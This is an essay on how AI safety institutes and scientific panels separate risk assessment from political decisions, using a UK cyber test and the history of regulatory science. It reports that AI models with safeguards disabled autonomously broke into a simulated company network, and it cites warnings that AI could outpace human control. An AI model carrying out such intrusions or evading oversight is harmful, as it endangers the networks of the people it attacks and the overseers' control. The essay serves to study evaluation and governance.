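# Scientific advice and political decision in AI safety bodies

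## The AI safety bodies and the line they are asked to keep

An AI safety body is a government AI safety institute or an official scientific panel that assesses what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes in November 2023, and the European Union and the United Nations have since added expert panels. Governments ask these bodies for scientific findings but keep the decisions for themselves, such as whether to restrict a model, whom to warn and how much to spend on defences. Climate panels and epidemic committees work in much the same way, and people who study scientific advice have argued for decades about whether findings can be kept separate from political decisions. Some defend a strict separation because voters can remove a minister but not a scientist. Others think political choices get into the findings anyway,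 and the separation only makes those choices harder to see.

### A test result and what it leaves undecided

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking test. Its staff had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network that an attacker can break into without hurting anyone. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range imitates a company network with no intentionally planted route in, and the testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

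Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage; the median was 15.4 hours and $168. The preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the range, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had reviewed the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

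This is a good finding by the standards of findings about AI, because it is specific, the testers repeated it, and it surprised the people who built the test. But a minister still has nearly everything to decide.

Some considerations make real-world harm less likely than the test result suggests, and others make it more likely. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said, in remarks that appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI believes that the models' true capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported. To get from 12 successes in 12 runs to an expected number of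 breached hospitals, one would have to know who can get hold of an unguarded model, what they want, and who is watching the network they attack, none of which the test measured.

Even if somebody did supply the number, a country would still have to decide how many break-ins to put up with in return for models that also help defenders find flaws and programmers write code. AISI came nearest to making that judgment when it said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. But OpenAI set that threshold, based partly on a view of how much danger is too much. AISI can test a model against the threshold without having any say in whether it is in the right place.

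The result from Zero Energy does not determine who should act. Haigh advised organisations to disconnect from the internet whatever does not need it, fix vulnerabilities within hours, and take offline any old system that nobody can patch or monitor. He could instead have addressed the developer or Parliament. The government was already promising a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Each of these measures places the burden on different people.

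Politicians who face the same technology therefore make different decisions. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international accord on AI in 2027. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts him with President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The two could agree on every test result from the range and still disagree about the accord.

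### Assessment, recommendation, value judgment

An *assessment* states what people know, how confident they are, and what could follow. "GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs with its safeguards off" is part of an assessment, and so are Haigh's warnings about what the runs do not prove.

A *recommendation* is a statement that someone should or should not take a particular action. Haigh's advice about old systems is a recommendation because, unlike the test result, it includes an action and a person to perform it.

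A *value judgment* is a judgment about what matters, how much, or to whom, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Recommendations always rest on at least one. Suppose a hospital has an old scanner that runs on software nobody can patch. The fact that a model can break into networks doesn't imply anything about what to do with the scanner until somebody adds that the safety of the hospital's records matters more than the scans patients would lose. Haigh's advice assumes a general judgment of this kind, which most people would probably accept but the hospital might not.

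The line between advisers and politicians is hard to keep because value judgments can appear in assessments as well as in recommendations. On 29 November 2026, two days before the hacking results came out, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and at his request the institute published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes several passages. In one, the directors say that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is an assessment with a stated level of confidence. In another, they say that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is largely a report on the state of the science, but it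 also involves a value judgment, because techniques are adequate or inadequate for keeping some harm below some level. A reader who would accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of new medicines will set that level differently from one who would not, even if both have read the same studies. Although the directors' statement recommends nothing, one cannot say whether it is true without first deciding how much safety is enough.

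None of this makes the directors' sentence improper. There may be so little evidence for the techniques that they would fall short on any sensible standard, and then the choice of standard hardly matters. Whether the choice matters has to be worked out case by case.

The last term, *regulatory science*, means science produced or reviewed to inform a policy decision, usually under time pressure and with incomplete evidence. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied the scientific advisers of American regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), contrasted it with ordinary research science, where researchers answer mainly to their peers and can wait for better data. The advisers she studied worked to deadlines set by others and answered to legislatures, courts and the press. AISI's hacking test fits this description. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November,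 and a typical successful run took more than 15 hours. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the results became public about two weeks later. A university group with the same questions could have spent another year finding out how the model fares against live defenders, but by then several newer models would probably have made its answer out of date.

### Five bodies

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count organisations like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Two national institutes and three expert panels are most relevant here.

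**The UK AI Security Institute** was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a ministry and the government funds it. The budget of October 2026 promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute publishes test results, research papers and a report on trends in frontier AI. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on the companies' goodwill. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. But no rule keeps it from advising ministers, and its website lists "to shape global policymaking" among its aims.

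**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), inside the Commerce Department. The government gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' November 2026 article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. At that point the head of NIST was filling in as director because the center had no permanent one. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

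The American centre also tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The Associated Press describes it as having stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the position at the end of the year, because on 24 November the centre released draft guidance for public comment. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", the administration's term for AI, and "uplift", meaning the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. It is guidance on how to test models, not a report of test results. The centre can recommend good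 practice to companies and report its findings to the rest of the government, but it cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

**The EU's scientific panel of independent experts** was created by a statute, the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission set out its rules in an implementing regulation of March 2025. The Commission selects up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers, and its AI Office provides the secretariat. The panel gives opinions and advice, mainly to that office. It may advise that a general-purpose model be classed under the Act as having "systemic risk", which places extra duties on the developer. It may also alert the office to a model it considers dangerous. The Commission then decides what to do. The panel may therefore make recommendations and, unlike either national institute, it advises a regulator.

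**The International AI Safety Report** has a standing organisation behind it. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed the idea, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the work. Britain pays for the secretariat, which is based in AISI. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate the members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers control the text. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations.

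**The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** is the newest of the five. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list proposed by the Secretary-General. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, with support from the UN Secretariat. The panel must give member states a summary report every year, and the resolution requires that report to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. The panel may therefore inform choices about AI but not say which to make, and it has no decision-making power.

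### Where the line runs, and who answers for it

None of these bodies can license or ban a model, so formally all five leave the decisions to others. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are barred from making certain statements, and a reader can see when they make one. The EU panel may make such statements, provided that somebody else acts on them. The two national institutes are limited mostly by their lack of powers. Nobody forbids AISI to make recommendations, and ministers seem to want them. When Burnham set out four guardrails for an international agreement on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. A standard for AI developers sets out what they should do. Within a few weeks, the same few hundred people at AISI may therefore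 be measuring the danger, advising the prime minister on how serious it is, and drafting the rules.

Someone who favours strict separation can reply that Burnham still has to choose whether to adopt the standards and answer for his choice. He does answer for it, up to a point. When he presented his case to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, they could ask him why he wanted an accord. But he rested much of his case on the institute's letter. If two unelected directors had already settled how much risk is too much by using the word "adequate" in that letter, they made part of the political choice before it reached him, and they did not give evidence that day.

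The rest of the subject depends on two questions. The first is whether an AI safety body can assess AI for a government without making political choices on the government's behalf. The second is how accountability works when it cannot: who has to explain the choice, to whom, and with what consequences if the explanation is poor.

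## Boundary work: how the line between science and politics is drawn

To say whether an AI safety body makes political choices, somebody must first decide which choices are political. People do *boundary work* when they mark some claims or activities as science and others as politics, and so allocate authority. For example, the AISI directors' sentence about whether safety techniques "will be adequate" is theirs to write if it summarises research, but belongs to the prime minister if it judges how much risk Britain should accept.

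The term "boundary work" comes from the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he asked how people separate science from non-science in practice. School administrators, for example, include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy without first settling what defines science. Philosophers had long looked for a defining feature, and Karl Popper proposed that observation must be able to refute a scientific theory. Gieryn found that scientists do boundary work for three purposes: to expand their authority into areas where others hold it, to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists, and to protect their autonomy from outside control.

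His example of expansion is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British science had little money and competed with the Church and engineers for public respect. The Church could still call the nation to prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, the clergy credited the prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal, never carried out, to have the country pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. In his quarrel with the clergy, Tyndall described science as empirical, because scientists check their theories against facts, and useful, because it improves people's material lives.

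The engineers posed a different problem, because many Victorians thought that self-taught mechanics had built the railways and telegraphs without any help from science. In response, Tyndall described science as theoretical and pursued for its own sake. When asked what use it was, he asked what practical value the *Iliad* had. He also said that brewers had learned from long experience how to make beer but couldn't explain why it went sour.

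Tyndall emphasised either the practical or the theoretical side of science, depending on which helped him at the time. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of lying, because science really is both. The strategy seems to have worked, since by 1914 the British government was spending £2 million a year on civil research.

Gieryn's example of exclusion is the campaign by Edinburgh anatomists against phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The phrenologist George Combe invited ordinary people to check his claims, and his opponents replied that only trained experts could judge them. The anatomists won, and phrenologists lost access to lecture halls and learned societies. Gieryn's example of autonomy is a 1982 report from a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American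 research. The panel answered that universities did basic science, which leaked little of military value, and that the government should leave it unrestricted. But the panel also argued that basic science was essential to American military technology and deserved more money.

### Eight billion mice

Government advisers often face questions that look scientific but that no scientist can answer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called them *trans-scientific*. His main example, which he worked out in numbers, was whether very low doses of radiation cause genetic mutations.

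Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. Authorities tolerated a yearly public dose of roughly 150 millirems, which for X-rays is about one two-hundredth as much. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg calculated that a direct experiment to detect such an increase would need about 8 billion mice for 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million for 60 per cent.

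The number is so large because mutations are rare, and one batch of mice will have more of them than another by luck. Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many mice, because adding mice reduces the influence of luck only slowly. Weinberg's figures roughly follow this rule. With a dose 30 times larger, the experimenter would need about 10 million mice, and would then have to explain what the results imply about people.

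AI testers face a similar sample-size problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model does some forbidden thing in fewer than one run in a million, they would need about three million runs in which it never happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on AISI's hacking range had a median cost of $168. At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million, and they would cover only the situations the testers had thought to include.

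Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for very different questions. One was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at about one in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Others were how a particular individual would behave, such as Khrushchev in the Cuban crisis, and which research is most worth funding. Harvey Brooks, in a letter also called *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed up questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction is important for AI because better methods may one day let researchers measure how often a model disobeys its instructions, but won't let them determine how much disobedience a country should tolerate.

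Some questions in the "not yet" group stay there for a long time. Ulsh (2012), in *The New Radiobiology*, notes that two expert bodies reviewed the effects of low-dose radiation in 2005. The US National Research Council found the evidence consistent with harm proportional to dose, down to zero. The French academies of science and medicine concluded the opposite.

Weinberg wanted scientists to say openly where science ends. Beyond that point, he thought, the public should take part, through politics or formal hearings where opposing experts question each other. He conceded that experts disagree about how far their expertise reaches and are often reluctant to admit its limits. He also described how engineering could avoid some of the questions science couldn't answer. Engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted radiation, so regulators could lower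 the limit without first settling the health effects of the old one.

### Risk assessment and risk management

During the 1970s, American regulators had to decide about asbestos, saccharin, formaldehyde and many other substances, often on thin evidence, and both industry and public-interest groups attacked their methods. Congress asked for a study of whether one organisation should assess the risks and another write the rules. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

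The report defined *risk assessment* as describing the harm that exposure to a hazard could do to people's health. *Risk management* means comparing the possible responses and choosing one, which requires value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and what it is reasonable to spend on reducing it. The report divided assessment into four steps:

1. **Hazard identification:** can the substance cause the illness at all?
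2. **Dose-response assessment:** how does the chance of illness change with the dose?
3. **Exposure assessment:** who comes into contact with the substance, how much of it and for how long?
4. **Risk characterisation:** given the answers so far, how much illness should one expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, lists 25 points in hazard identification and another 13 in dose-response assessment at which the assessor has to make a judgment, even though all four questions look like ones for scientists. At many of these points the evidence leaves several reasonable options. For example, the assessor has to decide whether a benign tumour in a rat counts as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Some benign tumours turn malignant but others probably don't, and counting them all will often make the chemical look more dangerous.

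The choice of a mathematical model can matter even more. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised the tumour rate by one percentage point. Regulators often worried about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. To estimate such small risks, assessors fit a curve to the results at high doses and extend it to lower ones. An earlier report had tried three models for this curve on the same carcinogen, to find the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7. An agency that set its limit by the third model would allow 90 times as much of the chemical as one that used the first.

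The committee acknowledged that scientists could not make all of these choices on scientific grounds alone. It wrote that a scientist's decision about which animals to rely on mixes fact, experience and personal values in a way "that cannot be disentangled easily". The scientist sees this as informed judgment, but an official may see it as a decision about how cautious the government should be. (Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of errors with unequally serious consequences.) The committee called such choices *risk assessment policy* and left them on the assessment side of the line, so assessment still involved policy as well as science.

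The National Academies committee wanted a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management within each agency. It did not recommend separate organisations, although people often remember its report for separating the two activities. The committee thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which separate organisations would not fix, and that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other. It asked agencies to write down the reasons for their choices and to adopt common guidelines, so that assessors would treat similar evidence alike.

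Some critics thought agencies didn't keep even the conceptual distinction. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, the economist Richard Belzer complained that federal assessors relied on cautious assumptions that mixed policy with science, made trivial hazards hard to tell from serious ones, and led the government to spend too much on tiny risks. In 2001 Congress's audit office, the GAO, also reported that agencies' procedures often included precautionary assumptions. Such assumptions may be sensible, but Belzer's point was that a politician handed a single number cannot tell how much caution is already in it.

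The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) kept the four steps and focused more on the default assumptions that assessors use when data are missing. The 2009 revision, *Science and Decisions*, recommended that agencies set out the possible responses before an assessment begins, so that assessors know which decision they are informing. It still said that managers should not dictate the results.

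### What a label does

Sheila Jasanoff, who studied the same agencies, argued in a 1987 article, *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, that labels such as "trans-science" and "risk assessment" both describe a question and assign it to somebody. If the choice between those three cancer models counts as science, outside experts may overrule the agency, but if it counts as policy, the agency may choose and must defend its choice to Congress and the courts. People therefore have a reason to prefer the label that gives the decision to whoever they expect to treat them better. The 1983 committee noted that an industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, was among those proposing a separate science panel.

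In an example from Weinberg's own article, experiments in Idaho had raised doubts about the emergency cooling system for nuclear reactors. Weinberg classed the dispute as scientific, and he worried that public pressure at licensing hearings might force a bad decision before the experts had finished. He may well have been right about the physics. But once people accept that the dispute is scientific, the public has to wait for the experts, even though people living near reactors bear the risk in the meantime.

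In *The Fifth Branch* Jasanoff applied this argument to regulators' advisory committees. One of her cases concerns Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping too early. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to ban it on food crops because one of its breakdown products had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The law required the EPA to submit the proposal to its Scientific Advisory Panel, which found serious faults in the animal studies and advised that the data could not support the agency's estimate of the risk. In early 1986 the EPA temporarily dropped the proposal and told the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to carry out new tests.

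The first results arrived in 1989 and again showed tumours. The EPA announced that it would seek a ban after all. A few weeks later a television programme about Alar frightened parents across the country, and within months Uniroyal stopped selling the chemical for use on food in the United States.

The panel had answered a question about the quality of some studies, which its members were qualified to judge. Scientists continued to argue about how dangerous Alar was, so the later tumours don't prove that the panel was wrong to find fault with the earlier evidence. But an agency cannot easily ban a chemical after its own advisers have called the data inadequate, so the panel's answer also helped to decide whether people would go on eating treated apples while the new tests ran. Evidence too weak for a journal article may still be enough to justify taking a chemical off apples, if growers can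 manage without it. The panel's answer made it look as though there had been no choice of standard, when somebody should have had to defend that choice.

Jasanoff proposes *serviceable truth* as an alternative to waiting for certainty. This is knowledge that passes scientific scrutiny and supports a reasoned decision, while assuring the people exposed to a risk that their interests have not been sacrificed to an impossible standard of proof. She also found that committees tended to be most successful politically when advisers and officials had some room to negotiate where the science stopped. The survey *Boundary work* cites her book as a leading example of that concept's use in policy. Serviceable truth has no test for what counts as serviceable, so a minister in a hurry can apply the term too freely.

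### Can a negotiated line be a good one?

Put together, these writers suggest an argument that none of them states in quite this form:

1. People negotiate the line between science and politics.
2. A line that people have negotiated can still be useful.
3. So we should judge a line by its effects, rather than by whether it follows some true border.

There is good evidence that people negotiate the line between science and politics on a middle range of questions, such as whether to count benign tumours, but the evidence is much weaker for other questions. Weinberg pointed out that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, catastrophe would follow unless the engineers had taken further precautions. No committee can change that by negotiating, or change the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on 12 runs out of 12. Gieryn also chose episodes in which people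 were already fighting over the line, so his cases are poor evidence of how often they fight over it.

The guidelines that the 1983 committee wanted show how a negotiated line can be useful. If an agency announces in advance that it will count benign tumours when it assesses a chemical's cancer risk, companies can plan for the rule, critics know what to attack, and an assessor can't count the tumours for one chemical and ignore them for the next. This holds even though science alone doesn't settle the rule. But the line is useful only to people who know where it was drawn, so Belzer's complaint still applies if the agency publishes the final number without the rule.

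Judging by effects is the least secure step. One can think that elected politicians should decide what to do because voters elected them, whether or not they decide well. The physicist Klaus Gottstein and the lawyer Nele Matz come close to this view in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (2007), where they say that what should be done "is a political, not a scientific decision". They want advisers to set out the options, with their costs and risks, and to stop there unless a government has told them precisely what goal it is pursuing. But they also say that scientists have a duty to speak up and specify remedies when the authorities overlook a danger, so even their fairly strict view gives some weight to effects.

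The effects of a line are also hard to measure. The 1983 committee compared agencies that separated assessment from management to different degrees and found no clear advantage in any arrangement. People also value the same effect differently. The delay over Alar, for example, suited apple growers better than it suited worried parents. The argument supports the more modest conclusion that a line's effects matter, and that it also matters whether the people affected can see and challenge the judgment behind the line.

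A common objection to this account is that it makes science political. Weinberg quotes the journalist Robert Bartley, who asked, "If all questions are political, why not leave them all to the politicians?" Gieryn invites the objection when he suggests treating descriptions of science as distinctively truthful or objective as ideologies. But one can accept his history without accepting that suggestion, because who has the authority to answer a question doesn't determine whether the answer is true. For example, the Edinburgh anatomists had professional reasons for keeping Combe out, but it is still true that bumps on the skull don't reveal a person's character.

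### Bias, capture and conflict of interest

Boundary work is easy to confuse with three more familiar faults, which can occur together with it or without it.

*Bias* is a slant in the assessment itself. The 1983 committee described how an agency might choose cautious assumptions for chemicals it wanted to regulate and relaxed ones for those it didn't. The results would be skewed even if everyone agreed that choosing the assumptions was the assessors' job.

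*Capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The lawyer Harold Green accused the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission of siding with companies that wanted reactor licences against members of the public who opposed them. Weinberg doubted this because many of the companies complained that the staff were slow and painstaking.

A *conflict of interest* exists when people have a personal or professional stake in what they are judging. The 1982 panel on secrecy, which was judging whether the government should restrict scientists, included representatives of organised science. Its conclusion suited the profession, as Gieryn observes, but may still have been correct.

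A ban on outside earnings can deal with a financial conflict of interest, and independent reviewers may catch a bias, but neither would settle whether AISI's directors or the prime minister should decide what "adequate" means.

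## Inductive risk: how value judgments enter a technical finding

Even if AISI's directors kept to questions that everybody counts as scientific, they would still have to decide how much evidence they need before reporting a danger. Requiring a lot of evidence could leave a real danger unreported, while requiring little could cause a false alarm. This is the problem of *inductive risk*, which arises because accepting a false claim has different consequences from rejecting a true one. The 1983 committee faced it in its study of chemicals. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about the problem is older.

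In the early 1950s many philosophers accepted that scientists' values influence what they choose to study. They didn't think this made science itself depend on values, because choosing a problem comes before solving it. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, agreed that the choice of problems proved little and offered a stronger argument:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
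2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner compares testing a drug with testing a batch of belt buckles. Both inspectors take a sample, one to find out whether the drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the other to look for defective buckles. The drug inspector should demand much more confidence before passing the batch, because a mistake could kill people. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them in that form.

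Statisticians make the same decision when they choose a significance level. A researcher who uses the common 5 per cent level accepts that about one in 20 experiments with no real effect will appear to show one. Nothing in the data requires 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Most researchers follow the custom of their field, which saves them from thinking about the consequences of error, even though a false positive may do more or less harm than a false negative.

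Hempel pointed out that a value judgment can't count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, so the argument from inductive risk doesn't license people to believe what they like. Someone who thinks that missing a danger would be disastrous has a reason to report it on weaker evidence, but no reason to think it more probable.

### The same slides, read three times

Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of an inquiry, when the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists also risk harmful errors earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. She took her examples from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant.

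In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical reported a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined them for cancer. Regulators came to rely on the study, so other pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers, one in 1980 for the EPA and a team of seven in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Nobody repeated the experiment. The table gives the number of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, according to each reading.

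| Daily dose, in nanograms per kilogram of body weight | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the 10-nanogram dose, the EPA's pathologist found three times as many rats with tumours as the paper industry's team did. The team was using a newer classification that was supposed to make such slides easier to judge, but its members still disagreed, so they voted and called it a consensus when four of the seven agreed.

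A pathologist must decide how to classify a borderline slide from a dioxin study. If she calls all such slides harmless, she will probably miss some tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If she calls them all tumours, companies may pay for controls that protect nobody. Maine relaxed its dioxin limit after the 1990 reading of the slides. Douglas concludes that a pathologist who can foresee these consequences ought to consider them.

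Studies usually guard against a slanted reading by hiding from the pathologists which rats received the chemical. A pathologist who tends to see too many tumours will then do so in the untreated rats too, and the difference between the groups will stay about the same. This works less well here because the two higher doses visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

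The table doesn't prove that anyone's values changed the count, since the newer classification may have been better. All three readings showed significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the untreated rats. But a regulator setting a limit also needs to know how large the effect is, and the readings differ a great deal on that.

The choice of method also mattered. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. As with Weinberg's mice, detecting such a small effect would have required far more animals, and even a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

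The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the untreated ones. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that the groups were too small to show the harm. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

Douglas thinks some scientists don't have to weigh the social consequences of error. Those consequences hardly matter when there is almost no chance of error, and in some research, such as work on beams of atoms, it is hard to see how a mistake could hurt anyone outside the field.

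### Report the probability and accept nothing

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis by the vet's standard, she endangers the children, and if she insists on the doctor's standard, the monkeys go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey argued that she should instead give both of them the probability and let each decide whether to use the vaccine.

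This division of labour is attractive for an AI safety body. AISI would estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, and the prime minister would decide how much danger is too much. Voters could hold him responsible for that decision.

Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal. He said that reporting a probability of 30 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among several serious difficulties that might be fatal to his own view, but he didn't think they could rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. His reply may work for what scientists privately believe, but it works less well for a report to a minister, because somebody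 has to decide whether to include a number.

Douglas's example of the rat livers shows a more practical difficulty. Anyone who calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer has to start from a count of tumours. If a pathologist has called every borderline slide harmless, an official who receives the probability can apply whatever standard of caution he likes, but he can't reclassify those slides and may not know that any were borderline. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works best when the choices behind a probability make little difference to it, or when the official can see what those choices were and how different ones would change the probability.

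### A rule for reporting a hazard

Jeffrey compares decisions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, and the same method gives a rule for deciding when to report a hazard. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Assume a correct decision causes no loss.

An adviser who reports the hazard is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of reporting is (1 − *p*) × *F*. An adviser who stays silent is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Reporting is better when silence would cost more:

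*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) > *F*, and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the rule:

**Report the hazard when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).**

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm (*M* = *F*), the adviser should report a hazard that is more than 50 per cent probable. If a miss is 20 times as bad (*M* = 20*F*), the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss (*F* = 4*M*), the threshold rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent.

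Suppose that three advisers all think a hazard is 30 per cent probable. The one who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm will report it, and the other two will not. A minister who hears only "we found a hazard" or "we did not find one" cannot tell that the advisers agreed about the evidence.

Only the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm matters, so nobody has to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe. They only have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Even this is hard for an adviser to answer alone, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A government that checks its networks after a warning loses much less than one that bans a useful product. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence and the chance that people will ignore a warning after several false alarms.

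### Hedge until the claim is beyond doubt

Often nobody can give a trustworthy probability. Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can still avoid value judgments by weakening their claims until hardly any doubt remains. They can report the result under each reading of the rat livers, at different significance levels, and for models with and without a threshold. They can also say that an outcome is possible, or that it follows from a certain assumption. Betz wants such statements to be as secure as the facts that officials already rely on without question, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic.

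Betz argues, on familiar democratic grounds, that unelected experts should not set a country's goals. He also thinks that climate scientists have shown how to keep value judgments out of their findings. In 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave its authors a guidance note that distinguishes six states of knowledge. When scientists understand a process poorly, the authors should say so. When scientists know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, the authors should report the direction without inventing a size for the change. They should give a full range of probabilities only when the evidence is much better.

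Douglas objected in 2009 that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, so a scientist who calls the estimate accurate enough is making another value judgment. Betz replies that this is true of only some statements of uncertainty. A scientist who says she doesn't know what a policy will do can be about as certain of that as anyone is of anything.

He seems to be right about this, but it may not help the minister much. Betz points out that mere possibilities can be useful to someone planning for the worst. But many things are possible, and somebody has to decide which to put in the report. "It is possible that this model could break into a hospital" and "it is possible that this model could not break into a hospital" may both be beyond doubt, but a minister who reads only the first will probably come away with a different impression from one who reads only the second.

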